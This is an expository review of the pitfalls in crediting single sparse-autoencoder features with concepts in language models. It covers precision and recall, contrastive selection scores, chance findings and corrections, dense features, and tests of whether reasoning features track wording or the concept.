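# Interpretation pitfalls of single-feature attribution in sparse autoencoder analyses of language models

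## What does it mean for a feature to stand for a concept?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on a language model's internal activations to break them into parts that a person can understand. Each part is one unit of the SAE, called a feature here and a latent in many papers. Only a few of the thousands or millions of features are active on a given text, and the texts that activate a particular feature often have something obvious in common. For example, one feature responds to Arabic text, another to court cases, and another to the Golden Gate Bridge.

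It is then easy to claim that the feature is the model's concept of Arabic, or of case law. Single-feature attribution means crediting one feature with representing, detecting or causing one concept. This is sometimes correct, but "is" can mean several things here, and each needs different evidence. A feature with zero activation is even easier to misread than an active one.

A concept is a property of a text or a behaviour of a model, whereas a feature is a number that an SAE computes. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, separate the two in much this way, and count a feature as interpretable when its values correspond to the presence or absence of a single concept. But Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, use "feature" for any concept or relation that researchers look for inside a model, as do many other authors. Using one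 word for both makes it easy to assume that a unit matches a concept by definition, when this is an empirical question.

### Directions and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each layer it computes a list of numbers for every token, called the activation vector. This vector has 512 entries in Pythia-70M, the small model on which Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues trained some early SAEs (*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, 2023). It can be pictured as an arrow in a space of 512 dimensions. According to the linear representation hypothesis, concepts correspond to directions in this space, so the further the arrow extends along the "French" direction, the more strongly French is present.

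The idea goes back to word embeddings, where taking the vector for "king", subtracting "man" and adding "woman" gives something close to "queen". How far this generalises was unclear even then. GloVe, a well-known set of word vectors, got 75% of such analogies right on one test and under 30% on a larger one, as Lee and colleagues recount. Chris Olah, in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), later tried to pin down what "linear" ought to mean: concepts combine by addition, and a more intense concept is a longer vector in the same direction. (On that reading a concept can take up several dimensions and still be linear.)

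A space of 512 dimensions has at most 512 mutually perpendicular directions, and a language model has to handle far more than 512 concepts. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) studied this problem in *Toy Models of Superposition* by training small networks on synthetic data. When each concept is present only rarely, the networks represent more concepts than they have dimensions by using directions that overlap a little, which is called superposition. Because the directions overlap, a concept that is present also produces a faint reading along the directions of absent concepts, an effect called interference. A faint reading is therefore weak evidence that its concept is present, and any method for picking concepts out of superposition has to decide which readings to ignore.

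### What the SAE computes

In the notation of Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, lightly simplified, an SAE consists of two lines:

```
z = σ(W_enc(x − b) + b_enc)
x̂ = W_dec z + b
```

Here x is the activation vector and b is a learned offset, which the SAE subtracts at the start and adds back at the end. Each row of W_enc is the encoder direction of one feature. Multiplying that row by x − b measures how far the activation vector extends in the feature's direction, and adding the feature's entry in b_enc gives the pre-activation. The function σ then sets most pre-activations to zero, and z holds the resulting values. The decoder builds an approximation x̂ of the original vector by adding up the decoder directions of the active features (the columns of W_dec), each multiplied by the feature's value in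 z.

The full set of features is called the dictionary. Training reduces the error between x and x̂ while keeping the number of active features small. It does not specify which concepts the features should represent.

SAEs differ mainly in σ. A ReLU SAE sets negative pre-activations to zero, and a training penalty on the size of z limits how many are positive. A TopK SAE keeps only the k largest positive pre-activations for each token. A JumpReLU SAE learns a separate threshold for each feature and sets pre-activations below it to zero.

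A toy example shows how this affects the output. The activation vectors have two entries and the SAE has three features, A, B and C, which is about the smallest possible case of superposition. With b = (1, 1), a token with x = (3, 2) gives x − b = (2, 1). The encoder directions are (1, 0) for A, (0, 1) for B and (−0.8, −0.6) for C, and b_enc is zero except for −0.1 on B. The pre-activations are then 2.0 for A, 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 for B and −1.6 − 0.6 = −2.2 for C.

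| Feature | Pre-activation | ReLU | TopK with k = 1 | JumpReLU with threshold 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| C | −2.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With JumpReLU, B and C are both zero, so they can't be distinguished from z alone. But if the second entry of x were 2.2 instead of 2, B's pre-activation would be 1.1 and B would be active, whereas C's pre-activation is 3.2 below its threshold. With TopK, B and C are also zero, but B has no fixed threshold. It is zero because A's pre-activation was larger, and it could be active with the same pre-activation on a token where A's was low.

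If the decoder directions equal the encoder directions, the decoder turns the JumpReLU output into x̂ = 2.0 × (1, 0) + (1, 1) = (3, 1). The true vector was (3, 2), and the missing piece, (0, 1), lies along B's direction. A feature can therefore be zero in z even when the activation vector has a component along that feature's direction.

### Labels, precision and recall

Features come out of training as numbered units without names. The usual way to name one is to run a large body of text through the model, collect the passages that activate the feature most strongly, and summarise what they have in common. Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025) call this method MaxAct in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*. There are too many features for people to name by hand, so a language model generally writes the summaries.

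As a rough check on the summary, Cunningham and colleagues had a language model predict the feature's activations on other passages from the description alone, and scored the description by the correlation between predicted and real activations. The first five features from one early layer, in an arbitrary ordering, scored 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19. The feature that scored 0.19 was described as "legal terms and court case references", which sounds like a good label. These are old results from a small model and shouldn't be taken as typical of current SAEs, but they show that a convincing description can predict activations badly.

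MaxAct also favours a feature's strongest activations. One of Cunningham's features responds to apostrophes when its activation is high, and to other punctuation too when its activation is low. A label based only on the strongest examples would omit the other punctuation. An alternative is to ignore the input and list the output words that the feature's decoder direction most promotes. Shu and colleagues report that these labels look more promising for controlling what a model writes. The two methods can give the same feature different names because one describes what activates the feature and the other describes what it promotes.

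To see how good a feature is as a detector, treat each activation as an alarm and compute two proportions:

```
precision = P(concept present | feature active)
recall    = P(feature active | concept present)
```

Anthropic calls these specificity and sensitivity. (Careful: "specificity" in medical statistics is something else, namely the share of concept-free cases in which the alarm stays off.)

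Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 passages concern contract law, and that a feature is active on 40 passages, 36 of them about contract law. Its precision is 36/40, or 90%, but its recall is only 36/100, or 36%. Someone who labels the feature by reading the 40 activating passages will think it is an excellent contract-law feature, because they never see the 64 contract-law passages where it was inactive. The apostrophe feature is a real example. Its strong activations are nearly all on apostrophes, but it misses many apostrophes, and Cunningham and colleagues found two other features that respond to the ones in words like "they'll" and "don't".

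Recall is harder to measure because it requires finding instances of the concept without using the feature. Anthropic had Claude 3.5 Sonnet rate 160,000 snippets of 128 tokens each for relevance to a concept, then counted how often the feature was active anywhere in the relevant ones. Even this sample did not contain enough text about the Golden Gate Bridge.

Precision can also mislead, because it depends on how common the concept is in the test. The contract-law feature gives a false alarm on 4 of the 900 other passages, and its precision is 90%. On 100,000 passages, of which again only 100 concern contract law, the same feature at the same rates would give 36 correct alarms and 444 false ones, and its precision would drop to 7.5%.

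### Four claims in one sentence

Somebody who writes "this feature is the concept of contract law" could mean any of four things.

Saying that a feature stands for a concept could mean that the feature detects the concept. Precision and recall on labelled examples measure this, but only for the kind of text tested. This is a fairly modest claim, and other methods can also detect concepts. Peng and colleagues review an evaluation with 113 yes-or-no tasks on activations from Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google. Classifiers that used the SAE's features did no better than probes, which are simple classifiers trained directly on the activation vectors.

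They could mean that the model represents the concept along this direction. Lee and colleagues give a precise version: fix a model, a location in it, a concept and a distribution of texts, and the concept is linearly represented there if some linear function of the activations predicts it with an expected loss below a stated tolerance. A probe can show that. But "some linear function" is weaker than "this feature's direction", and single-feature attribution needs the stronger statement. (Which direction, anyway? Encoder and decoder directions can differ. Cunningham and colleagues forced them to be equal, partly to get rid of this ambiguity.)

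Researchers can also easily get the concept slightly wrong. Lee and colleagues cite the example of OthelloGPT, a model trained on move sequences from the board game Othello. Linear probes reached only 62–75% accuracy when classifying stones as black or white, but 99% when classifying them as "my stone" or "your stone". *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) warns that a direction found from contrasting examples may also contain other factors that happened to co-occur in them.

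A third meaning is that the model uses the direction to produce its output. A probe cannot establish this, because information can be present in the activations without anything downstream depending on it. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) draws a related theoretical distinction between a concept having a direction and the next layer being able to read it off precisely enough. Researchers can get evidence of use by changing the activations along the direction and checking whether the output changes as expected for that concept. When Cunningham and colleagues removed the apostrophe feature's contribution, the main effect was a lower score for "s" as the next token, which fits the concept because "s" often follows an apostrophe. The same feature misses many apostrophes, so a feature can have low recall for a concept and still affect the output as expected.

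Finally, they could mean that training, usually a particular round of fine-tuning, created the concept. Testing this requires comparing the model before and after, ideally with a differently fine-tuned model as a control. Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, passed activations from before and after fine-tuning through one SAE from the base model. The activation vectors stayed very similar, but their decompositions into features diverged significantly. Every feature in that SAE existed before the fine-tuning, so a feature becoming active afterwards shows that the activations changed, but not whether the model acquired anything new.

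### The strong feature hypothesis

People probably move so easily between these claims partly because of two background assumptions, which Lewis Smith, a researcher on Google DeepMind's interpretability team, criticises in *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024). The first is the strong form of the linear representation hypothesis, in which all or nearly all the variables a network computes with are directions (in the weak form, only some or many are). The second is that each such direction has a single meaning that a person can understand in isolation. If both were true, a big enough catalogue of features would completely describe the model, and a feature that detected a concept well would have a good chance of being what the model computes with.

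Smith thinks the evidence for the weak form is good but doubts the rest. His simplest example is a counter in a program's loop, which has a clear function but corresponds to nothing in the input or output. He also imagines a model that represents three colours and three shapes separately. An SAE with spare features could learn the nine coloured shapes instead of the six underlying properties, and each of the nine would look meaningful. Some knowledge may also have no direction at all, just as a chess program could move its knights correctly using a collection of heuristics, without explicitly representing the rule.

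This makes success with one feature weak evidence about the next, but it doesn't make SAEs useless. Lee and colleagues add that the weak hypothesis is nearly impossible to refute, because it covers only "some" cases and anyone can say that a counterexample isn't one of them. They propose making the claim about one concept at a time, in one model, at one location, on one stated distribution of texts.

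### Which data?

The phrase "on one stated distribution of texts" is harder to apply than it sounds, because three bodies of text are involved. The first is the text that trained the language model, including any fine-tuning text; a trained domain is a kind of text in this body. The second is the text run through the model to train the SAE. The third is the text on which a researcher checks which features are active.

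Which concepts an SAE has features for depends partly on the text used to train the SAE. In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, O’Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) argue that an SAE with a fixed number of features, trained on varied text, uses them for frequent, generic patterns. When they trained SAEs only on medical text, more of the capacity went to medical features. This difference reflects the SAE's training text rather than the language model's knowledge of medicine.

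Suppose a hospital fine-tunes a model on discharge notes. A researcher studies the model with an SAE trained on the base model's activations on general web text, and tests it on medical exam questions. A feature labeled "discharge summary" stays at zero. The fine-tuning may have changed nothing along that feature's direction. The SAE's training data may have included so few discharge notes that the feature captures only the kind people post on the web. Or the exam questions may not resemble discharge notes. Saying that the domain was "in the training data" doesn't help unless we know whether that means the model's training data or the SAE's.

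### Words for inactivity

"Dark feature" has no settled meaning, and related terms are little clearer. When Olah wrote about dark matter in 2024, he meant concepts too rare for an SAE to have picked up. For example, a dictionary of 13 million features had features for some San Francisco neighbourhoods, while Claude could answer questions about individual street intersections. Muhamed, Diab and Smith, in *Decoding Dark Matter*, likewise use "dark matter features" for rare concepts that ordinary SAEs struggle to capture. Engels, Smith and Tegmark, in *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), mean the variance in the activations that the SAE leaves unexplained, and the "dark subspace" of *The Dark Subspace of Fine-Tuning Memorisation* (2026) also concerns what the reconstruction leaves out. Readers therefore have to work out whether "dark" in a given paper refers to a unit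 that exists but is off, a concept that has no unit, or part of a vector.

Plainer words avoid most of this confusion. A dead feature doesn't activate on any input in a large sample. A silent feature activates on some inputs, but not on the ones under study. Engels and colleagues use "dark matter" to mean the part of the activations that the SAE fails to reconstruct, so dark matter isn't a feature.

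How well we can tell a dead feature from a silent one depends on the sample size. Simon and colleagues define a dead feature as one that never activates on any input, but nobody can test every input. A feature that activates on each token independently with probability one in ten million has about a 90% chance of never activating in a sample of a million tokens, so it would probably look dead. In the toy example, the missing (0, 1) is dark matter. B and C are both inactive on the one token shown, so we can't tell from it whether C is dead or merely silent.

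## How are features that activate on a domain found?

To find features that activate on a domain, such as contract law, researchers usually compare texts from the domain with texts from outside it and select the features with higher activations on the domain texts. This contrastive selection takes little compute, and researchers don't have to guess beforehand what the features will look like. But it only finds features that distinguish those two particular sets of texts, which usually differ in more than topic, so a selected feature may respond to something other than the domain.

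### The contrastive procedure

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) used a typical version of this method to look for features of reasoning. One of their domain sets consisted of worked solutions to 1,000 hard mathematics problems, and the comparison texts came from the Pile, a large collection of general text. They took 1,000 texts from each set, cut each text to 64 tokens, and ran both sets through the same language model and then through an SAE, which had 16,384 features for most of their models. The next section discusses whether their candidate features track reasoning or only its usual wording.

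Each feature now has 64 values per text, one for each token. Pooling reduces them to a single number. Ma and colleagues used the maximum, but other options are the mean and the frequency, which is the share of tokens on which the feature is active. Each feature then has 1,000 numbers from the domain and 1,000 from the comparison texts. The researcher scores each feature on how much the two groups differ and keeps the highest-scoring features, of which Ma and colleagues kept 100.

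Ma and colleagues tried three scores:

```
Cohen's d       = (mean_dom − mean_comp) / s
s²              = [(n_dom − 1)·s_dom² + (n_comp − 1)·s_comp²] / (n_dom + n_comp − 2)

ROC-AUC         = P(a_dom > a_comp) + ½·P(a_dom = a_comp)

frequency ratio = (f_dom + 0.01) / (f_comp + 0.01)
```

Cohen's d divides the difference between the group means by s, the typical spread within a group, so d is large when the difference is large compared with the ordinary variation from text to text. Here n is the number of texts, and s_dom and s_comp are the standard deviations. By convention, a d of 0.8 counts as a large effect.

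ROC-AUC is the probability that a random domain text has a higher pooled value, a, than a random comparison text, with ties counting half. A useless feature gets 0.5. Only the order of the values matters, so a few enormous activations can't inflate it, and it rewards features that are higher on the domain consistently. (Ma and colleagues print the formula without the tie term. For SAE features this term matters, because so many values are exactly zero.)

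The frequency ratio compares f, the share of texts that activate the feature, between the domain and comparison texts. The 0.01 keeps the ratio finite when f_comp is zero. The ratio is higher for features that activate mostly within the domain, regardless of how strongly they activate, except that Ma and colleagues count a text only if the feature's pooled value exceeds a small threshold.

The scores can disagree badly. Here are three invented features:

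| Feature | Domain texts | Comparison texts | Cohen's d | ROC-AUC | Frequency ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | active on 20%, value 1 | never active | 0.71 | 0.60 | 21 |
| E | always active, mean 10, spread 1 | always active, mean 9, spread 1 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 1 |
| F | never active | never active | undefined | 0.50 | 1 |

Feature D activates only on domain texts, but on only one in five of them. Feature E activates on every text and only slightly more strongly on domain texts, yet it ranks above D on two of the three scores. The frequency ratio is the same for E as for F, which doesn't activate on either set, so we can't tell from a low ratio whether a feature is inactive or unselective.

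Ma and colleagues compared the scores in only one configuration, where the three top-100 lists overlapped substantially. This is limited evidence that the scores agree, because every feature had to pass the same filter before the ranking: a d of at least 0.3, a ROC-AUC of at least 0.6 and a significance test. A feature active on 10% of domain texts and on nothing else has a ROC-AUC of 0.55, so it would not reach any of the lists.

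### What changes the ranking

The comparison text matters most, I would expect, in any domain with a strong house style.

Suppose the domain is contract law. If a researcher compares contract-law text with general web text, the top-ranked features will include features for contracts, but also for legal language of any kind, formal prose and numbered clauses. If the comparison is with criminal judgments instead, the general legal features should no longer rank near the top, and the remaining features will be more specific to contract law. Both lists are valid, but they differ, so calling both "the contract-law features" is ambiguous.

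The choice of domain texts also affects which features are found. Ma and colleagues kept the Pile as the comparison but replaced the mathematics solutions with general questions that had written-out reasoning. Across six combinations of model and layer, the two top-100 lists shared only 11 to 32 features, although both were supposed to contain features of reasoning.

The choice of pooling rule can reverse the result. Suppose each text has 64 tokens, and a feature is active on one token in each domain text, with a value of 20, and on ten tokens in each comparison text, with a value of 2. The maximum is 20 against 2, so it looks like a strong domain feature. The mean is 20/64 in both, so it looks neutral. The frequency is 1/64 against 10/64, so it looks like a feature of the comparison text. *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* (2025) instead keeps the N largest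 activations on each token and sums them over the text. These sums tend to grow with the length of the text.

A feature's maximum activation over a text tends to rise with the text's length, because a longer text gives the feature more chances to activate. A feature that is active on a random 1% of tokens, whatever the topic, will be active at least once in 47% of 64-token texts and in 99% of 512-token texts. If the domain texts have 512 tokens and the others have 64, the feature's frequency ratio is about 2 even though it has no preference for the domain. Cutting all texts to the same length removes this problem, but features that need a long context may then never activate. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) instead grouped their prompts by task, answer and length in tokens. They argue that pooling the groups would have turned the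 comparison largely into one between answers and lengths.

### Chance findings

As an illustration, imagine an SAE with 16,384 features, none of which has anything to do with the domain. A researcher tests each one for a difference between the two sets of texts and accepts it if p is below 0.01. Each test has a 1% chance of a false positive, so about 164 features pass. With a two-sided test, roughly half of these favour the domain. (The number will be lower if many features are zero on every text, since those can't show a difference.)

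The largest effect size that chance alone would produce depends on the number of texts. With 1,000 texts on each side, the highest-scoring of 16,384 features unrelated to the domain would reach a Cohen's d of roughly 0.18, assuming that the group means vary approximately normally. With 50 on each side, it would reach about 0.8, which is conventionally considered a large effect. The top 100 features in Ma and colleagues' main experiments had average d values between 0.675 and 1.043, so chance is a poor explanation for those lists.

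The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the p-value threshold by the number of tests. For 16,384 tests, a threshold of 0.01 becomes about 0.0000006. This limits the chance of even one false positive, but it discards features with real but weak effects. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which Guo and colleagues applied within each task, instead limits the expected share of false positives among the features kept. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and gives each one a threshold, which is its rank times the target share, divided by the number of tests. It then finds the last p-value at or below its threshold and keeps the features up to and including that one.

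Geneticists face the same problem, and *Discovering Concepts in Learned Representations using Statistical Inference and Interactive Visualization* (2022) compared the search for concept directions to screening for disease-causing genes. In *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, Enkhbayar (2025) applied a more elaborate method of this kind to features of Pythia-70M. For each feature he generated a "knockoff", an artificial copy with similar correlations to the other features but no connection to the labels except through the originals. He then trained a classifier on the originals and copies together to predict whether film reviews were positive or negative. If a feature is useless, the classifier should rely more on the copy about as often as it relies more on the original. The number of features for which it relies clearly more on the copy therefore estimates how many originals are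 clearly favored by chance.

Enkhbayar tested 512 features and selected 129, with a target of 10% false discoveries. A feature can be left out because its signal is weak or because another feature carries the same information, so the result doesn't support Enkhbayar's conclusion that the other three quarters carry no relevant signal. The 10% is an expected value over repetitions, so the proportion of false discoveries among these 129 could be higher. It also relies on approximating the activations by a normal distribution, which is questionable when many of them are zero.

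A permutation test needs fewer assumptions. The researcher shuffles the labels "domain" and "comparison" among the texts, reruns the whole selection and records the best score. Repeating this 1,000 times shows what scores chance can produce with these features, given how often they are zero and how they correlate with each other. A candidate found with the real labels should score higher than nearly all of the best scores from the shuffles. Texts from the same document have to share a label in every shuffle, because otherwise the test underestimates how much two sets of documents differ by chance.

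Even when a top-scoring feature does respond to the domain, its score on the texts used to select it is usually too high, partly because of chance. Measuring it again on held-out texts, preferably from other documents, corrects for this. Guo and colleagues selected features on 7,063 prompts and evaluated them on a separate 1,755.

These checks show that a feature really does activate differently on two sets of texts, but not which difference between the texts it responds to. More data won't help, because a feature for semicolons will also separate contracts from blog posts in held-out texts. Ruling out a suspected property requires comparing texts that are alike in that property. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides et al., 2026) reports this kind of comparison for a model that reads light pulses from a particle detector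 in the Antarctic ice. The best feature for bright, clean events had a ROC-AUC of 0.91 on held-out events. This fell to 0.79 after the events were matched on five other properties, including total charge and number of pulses, so part of the original separation probably came from those properties. Matching is harder for text because nobody has a complete list of the properties to match.

### Precision outside the test

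The contract-law feature lost most of its precision when its concept became rarer. Contrastive tests are especially likely to make precision look high, because they normally have as many domain texts as comparison texts. Suppose a feature is active on 90% of domain texts and 2% of others. In a test with 1,000 of each, it is active on 900 domain texts and 20 others, so its precision is 98%.

Now suppose that the domain makes up 1% of a corpus of 10,000 texts. The feature is active on 90 of the 100 domain texts and on 198 of the 9,900 others:

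```
precision = 90 / (90 + 198) ≈ 31%
```

The frequency ratio is about 30 in both cases, so it gives no hint of the difference.

To reach 90% precision in this corpus, the feature could activate on only about 0.1% of the other texts. A comparison set of 1,000 texts is too small to check this, because a feature with that rate would be expected to activate on only one of them. Even if it activated on none, its true rate could plausibly be 0.3%, which would put its precision at about 75%. Showing that a feature is specific to a rare domain therefore requires many more comparison texts than domain texts.

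### Filtering out punctuation and style

Using several comparison corpora makes it less likely that a feature is selected because of an irrelevant difference, at least if it has to be more active on the domain corpus than on each of the others, not just their average. *Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features* (Winnicki, Gnanasekaran and Darve, 2026) aims to map the biology features in two SAEs with about 65,000 features each. Many of the features active on a biology textbook respond to punctuation, formatting or general turns of phrase, so the paper compares the book with two other textbooks, on history and geology, which share its expository style but not its subject.

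Their first, statistical step discards features that are barely active on the biology book, then ranks the rest mainly by enrichment and localisation. Enrichment measures how much more characteristic a feature is of the biology book than of the other two, and localisation measures how concentrated its activations are in particular chapters or subchapters. A photosynthesis feature should score high on both, whereas a comma feature should score low because commas also appear in history books and in every chapter.

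In the second step, the pipeline takes the top 30,000 features and drops those whose description is missing or concerns only surface form. For each remaining feature, it collects the description, sentences from the biology book that activate the feature, and evidence from the comparison books. An automated judge then decides whether the concept is visible in the sentences, whether it belongs to the biology in that part of the book, and whether it fits there better than in the comparison material. The judge needs the sentences because descriptions can mislead. When Winnicki and colleagues later labelled links between features, they found that a feature described as "yellow" was linked to national parks mostly through sentences about Yellowstone.

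A shortlist of 30,000 features is far too long to contain only biology concepts from an introductory textbook, so much of the separation of biology from general discourse depends on the judge. Winnicki and colleagues report no error rate for it. Their main evidence is that a graph of the surviving features reproduces the structure of the book. At sentence level, 87% of the total link weight joins features that belong mainly to the same chapter. But the shortlist already favored features concentrated in particular chapters, so some of this agreement results from the selection method. A feature for fossils would also probably look less distinctive than it should, because the comparison books include geology textbooks, which discuss fossils too.

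### Dense features

Some real features, like feature E in the table, are active on nearly every text. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) call a feature dense if it is active on more than 10% of tokens. They studied such features mainly in Gemma 2 2B. A feature that is active on a random 10% of tokens will be active at least once in 99.9% of 64-token texts. Its frequency ratio is then close to 1, but ranking by Cohen's d can still place it near the top if its activations are slightly higher on the domain.

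Counting a dense feature as a domain feature would usually be a mistake. Some dense features track how far a token is from the start of the sentence, paragraph or text, so their activations will differ between two corpora with different sentence lengths. Others respond to content words (nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs), which may simply be more common in technical prose. In the last layers, some dense features promote next tokens that begin with a particular letter.

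The most misleading features seem to change meaning with context. Sun and colleagues describe a pair of features that distinguished facts about casinos from the search for a buyer in one document, and healthcare from press conferences in another. Steering the model along such directions often shifted its output towards whatever the feature had appeared with in that document. For the casino pair, a language model acting as judge found 4% of cases unclear when given examples from the same document, and 71% when given examples from elsewhere. A domain set drawn from only a few documents could easily make such a feature look like a topic detector.

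Dense features often come in pairs with nearly opposite directions. An SAE feature's activation can't be negative, so it takes two features to represent a quantity that can be positive or negative. A contrastive ranking may then present one feature as typical of the domain and the other as typical of everything else, even though both represent the same quantity.

Sun and colleagues removed the subspace spanned by the dense features from the model's activations and trained a new SAE on what was left, which learned very few dense features. When they instead removed the subspace spanned by an equal number of ordinary features, dense features appeared again. This is good evidence that dense features reflect something in the activations and are not an accident of SAE training. It doesn't show that each one has a clear meaning. Sun and colleagues could explain fewer than half of them, and suspect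 that some are noisy mixtures of several sparse features.

In the neutrino model, one dense feature has a mean activation that rises strongly with the brightness of events, but it can't reliably tell bright events from dim ones, so Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues did not count it as a brightness feature. Setting it to zero nevertheless increased the error in the predicted direction of bright, clean events by 15 degrees. Removing their best validated feature changed the error by 0.03 degrees, about as much as removing unrelated features with similar activation rates. A filter that discarded dense features as noise would have removed a feature that mattered far more to this prediction than the best validated one.

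## Does the feature track the concept or its usual wording?

A feature that is more active on worked solutions than on general text may respond to the reasoning in them. It may also respond to phrases that often accompany reasoning, such as "First, I need to". To find out which, we need texts that contain one without the other. This table adapts some examples from Ma and colleagues:

| | With the phrase | Without the phrase |
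|---|---|---|
| **Reasoning** | "First, I need to" work out how many stamps Lily had | Nine cookies shared among three friends makes three each |
| **No reasoning** | "First, I need to" wipe the table | An ordinary news report |

A feature for reasoning should be active in both cells of the top row, and a feature for the phrase should be active in both cells of the left column. Contrastive selection mostly compares texts like the stamps example with texts like the news report, where both kinds of feature behave the same way. Ma and colleagues also tested texts like the cookies and table examples.

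Their strict standard in effect requires a genuine reasoning feature to be active on reasoning, however it is worded, and inactive on text without reasoning, even text that sounds like reasoning.

Ma and colleagues report 22 configurations. The 14 main ones cover three layers each of Gemma-3-12B-Instruct and Gemma-3-4B-Instruct and one layer of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, with each layer tested on both the mathematics solutions and the general questions. Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Gemma-2-2B add six more. The last two repeat one Gemma 3 configuration with ROC-AUC or the frequency ratio in place of Cohen's d. All the models are small open models from 2024 and 2025. In each configuration, they tested the 100 highest-ranked features, except for Gemma-2-9B on the mathematics solutions, where the results cover only 78.

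### Adding words to ordinary text

For each feature, Ma and colleagues listed the tokens on which it was most active on average and the two-token and three-token sequences that activated it most. They then inserted some of these into 64-token passages from the Pile in eight ways. Four ways used three single tokens, which they put at the start of the passage, at scattered points, in place of existing tokens, or in a list with commas. The other four used the longer sequences.

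They compared 500 passages with insertions to 500 without, calculated Cohen's d for each strategy, and classified the feature by its largest d. The shares below are totals over the 1,400 candidates in the 14 main configurations (some features appear more than once, because both sets of reasoning texts selected them):

| Class | Largest d | Share of candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Token-driven | 0.8 or more | 44% |
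| Partially token-driven | 0.5 to 0.8 | 12% |
| Weakly token-driven | 0.2 to 0.5 | 18% |
| Context-dependent | below 0.2, or not significant | 26% |

The paper's abstract reports that 45% to 90% of candidates respond to a few inserted tokens across all 22 configurations, but this range is correct only for the 14 main ones. The figure is 43% for two Gemma 2 configurations, and 95% and 96% for the two configurations with alternative rankings, so the full range is 43% to 96%.

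This figure also counts the weak class, where the effects can be very small. If activations were normally distributed, a d of 0.2 would mean that a random passage with insertions has a higher activation than one without them 56% of the time. Leaving out the weak class lowers the range for the main configurations to 29–75%. The older Gemma 2 models are much less sensitive, with at most 8% of candidates in the token-driven class.

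Taking the largest of eight effects inflates the result a little more. With 500 passages on each side, a feature that doesn't respond at all would still have a largest d of about 0.09 on average, if the eight comparisons were independent. This inflation is too small to produce a d of 0.8, but it could push a borderline feature out of the context-dependent class.

A more serious problem is that Ma and colleagues left the comparison passages unchanged. They break down the results by strategy for only one configuration, in which putting tokens at the start worked best for about 70% of the features. Putting three unrelated words at the start might also change some activations, so adding such words to the comparison passages would show how much of the effect depends on the particular words.

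A large d also doesn't mean that a feature becomes as active as it is on reasoning texts. For Gemma-3-12B-Instruct at layer 22, the mean activation was 417 on the mathematics solutions without insertions, 550 on the same solutions with three words inserted, and 558 on the reasoning texts. The corresponding medians were 26, 69 and 144, so a few features with huge activations probably account for much of the similarity between the last two means.

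Even so, 44% of the candidates reached a d of 0.8 when less than 5% of the text changed. Three stray words are unlikely to turn a passage from the Pile into reasoning, so the usual wording explains these features better than the concept does.

Ma and colleagues also calculated how much of each feature's total activation falls on its 30 most activating tokens, and this measure agrees surprisingly poorly with the token-insertion test. The average share was lowest, at 40%, for Gemma-3-4B-Instruct at layer 17 on the mathematics solutions, yet 90% of the candidates there responded to inserted tokens. A feature can therefore be active on many different words and still be easy to trigger with a few of them.

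### Counterexamples written by a language model

Some features need more than a few words in the right place. For these, Ma and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro, a language model from Google, look for counterexamples. Gemini received the feature's most activating tokens and some reasoning texts that strongly activated it, and proposed a hypothesis about the pattern that the feature detects. It then wrote two kinds of test:

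- **False positives** are texts without reasoning that contain the supposed pattern. They count if the feature's activation exceeds half of its maximum on the original reasoning texts.
- **False negatives** are paraphrases of the reasoning texts that keep the meaning and change the wording. They count if the activation is below 5% of that same maximum.

If a feature's activation reaches 600 on the original texts, a false positive must activate it above 300 and a false negative must leave it below 30. Gemini wrote five candidates of each kind per round and stopped after finding at least three valid ones of each, or after ten rounds. It then gave a final interpretation and decided whether the feature was a genuine reasoning feature.

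Ma and colleagues put up to 20 context-dependent features from each configuration through this procedure. The main experiments included 248, and none of them passed. Gemini called 236 of them confounds with high confidence. The other eight configurations add 126 features, which also all failed. Finding counterexamples was usually quick: three quarters of the features took one or two rounds, and only three ran to the limit of ten. (These counts cover 153 features, not 248.)

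Some individual cases are strong evidence that a feature tracks wording rather than a concept. One feature in Gemma-3-4B-Instruct activated at about 677 on the "I" in "First, I need to", whether the writer was planning a calculation or wiping a table. When Gemini solved the same arithmetic problems without this phrase, the activation nearly vanished. Another feature, which seemed to track breaking a problem into parts, responded to words like "separately" and "individually" in instructions for packing china.

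How much does a score of zero out of 248 prove?

Features that fail this test may still be good detectors on natural text. Gemini was given the words that activated the feature and had up to 50 attempts at each kind of counterexample, so three successes show that counterexamples exist but not how common they are. Suppose that 40 out of 1,000 passages contain reasoning, and that a feature is active exactly when a certain phrase occurs. The phrase occurs in 30 of the 40 reasoning passages and in 2 of the others. Then the feature's precision is 30/32, or 94%, and its recall is 30/40, or 75%. It would fail the test if Gemini used the phrase in passages without reasoning, but it would be a useful detector on this corpus.

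Some of the counterexamples are also debatable. In a text meant to contain no reasoning, the narrator works out whether some car tyres are properly inflated, looks up the recommended pressure and decides which tyre looks low, which sounds like practical reasoning. Another text, meant to paraphrase reasoning, asserts that ethical risks are most prominent during data collection without working anything out. A feature that was active on the first text and inactive on the second might be responding correctly to reasoning.

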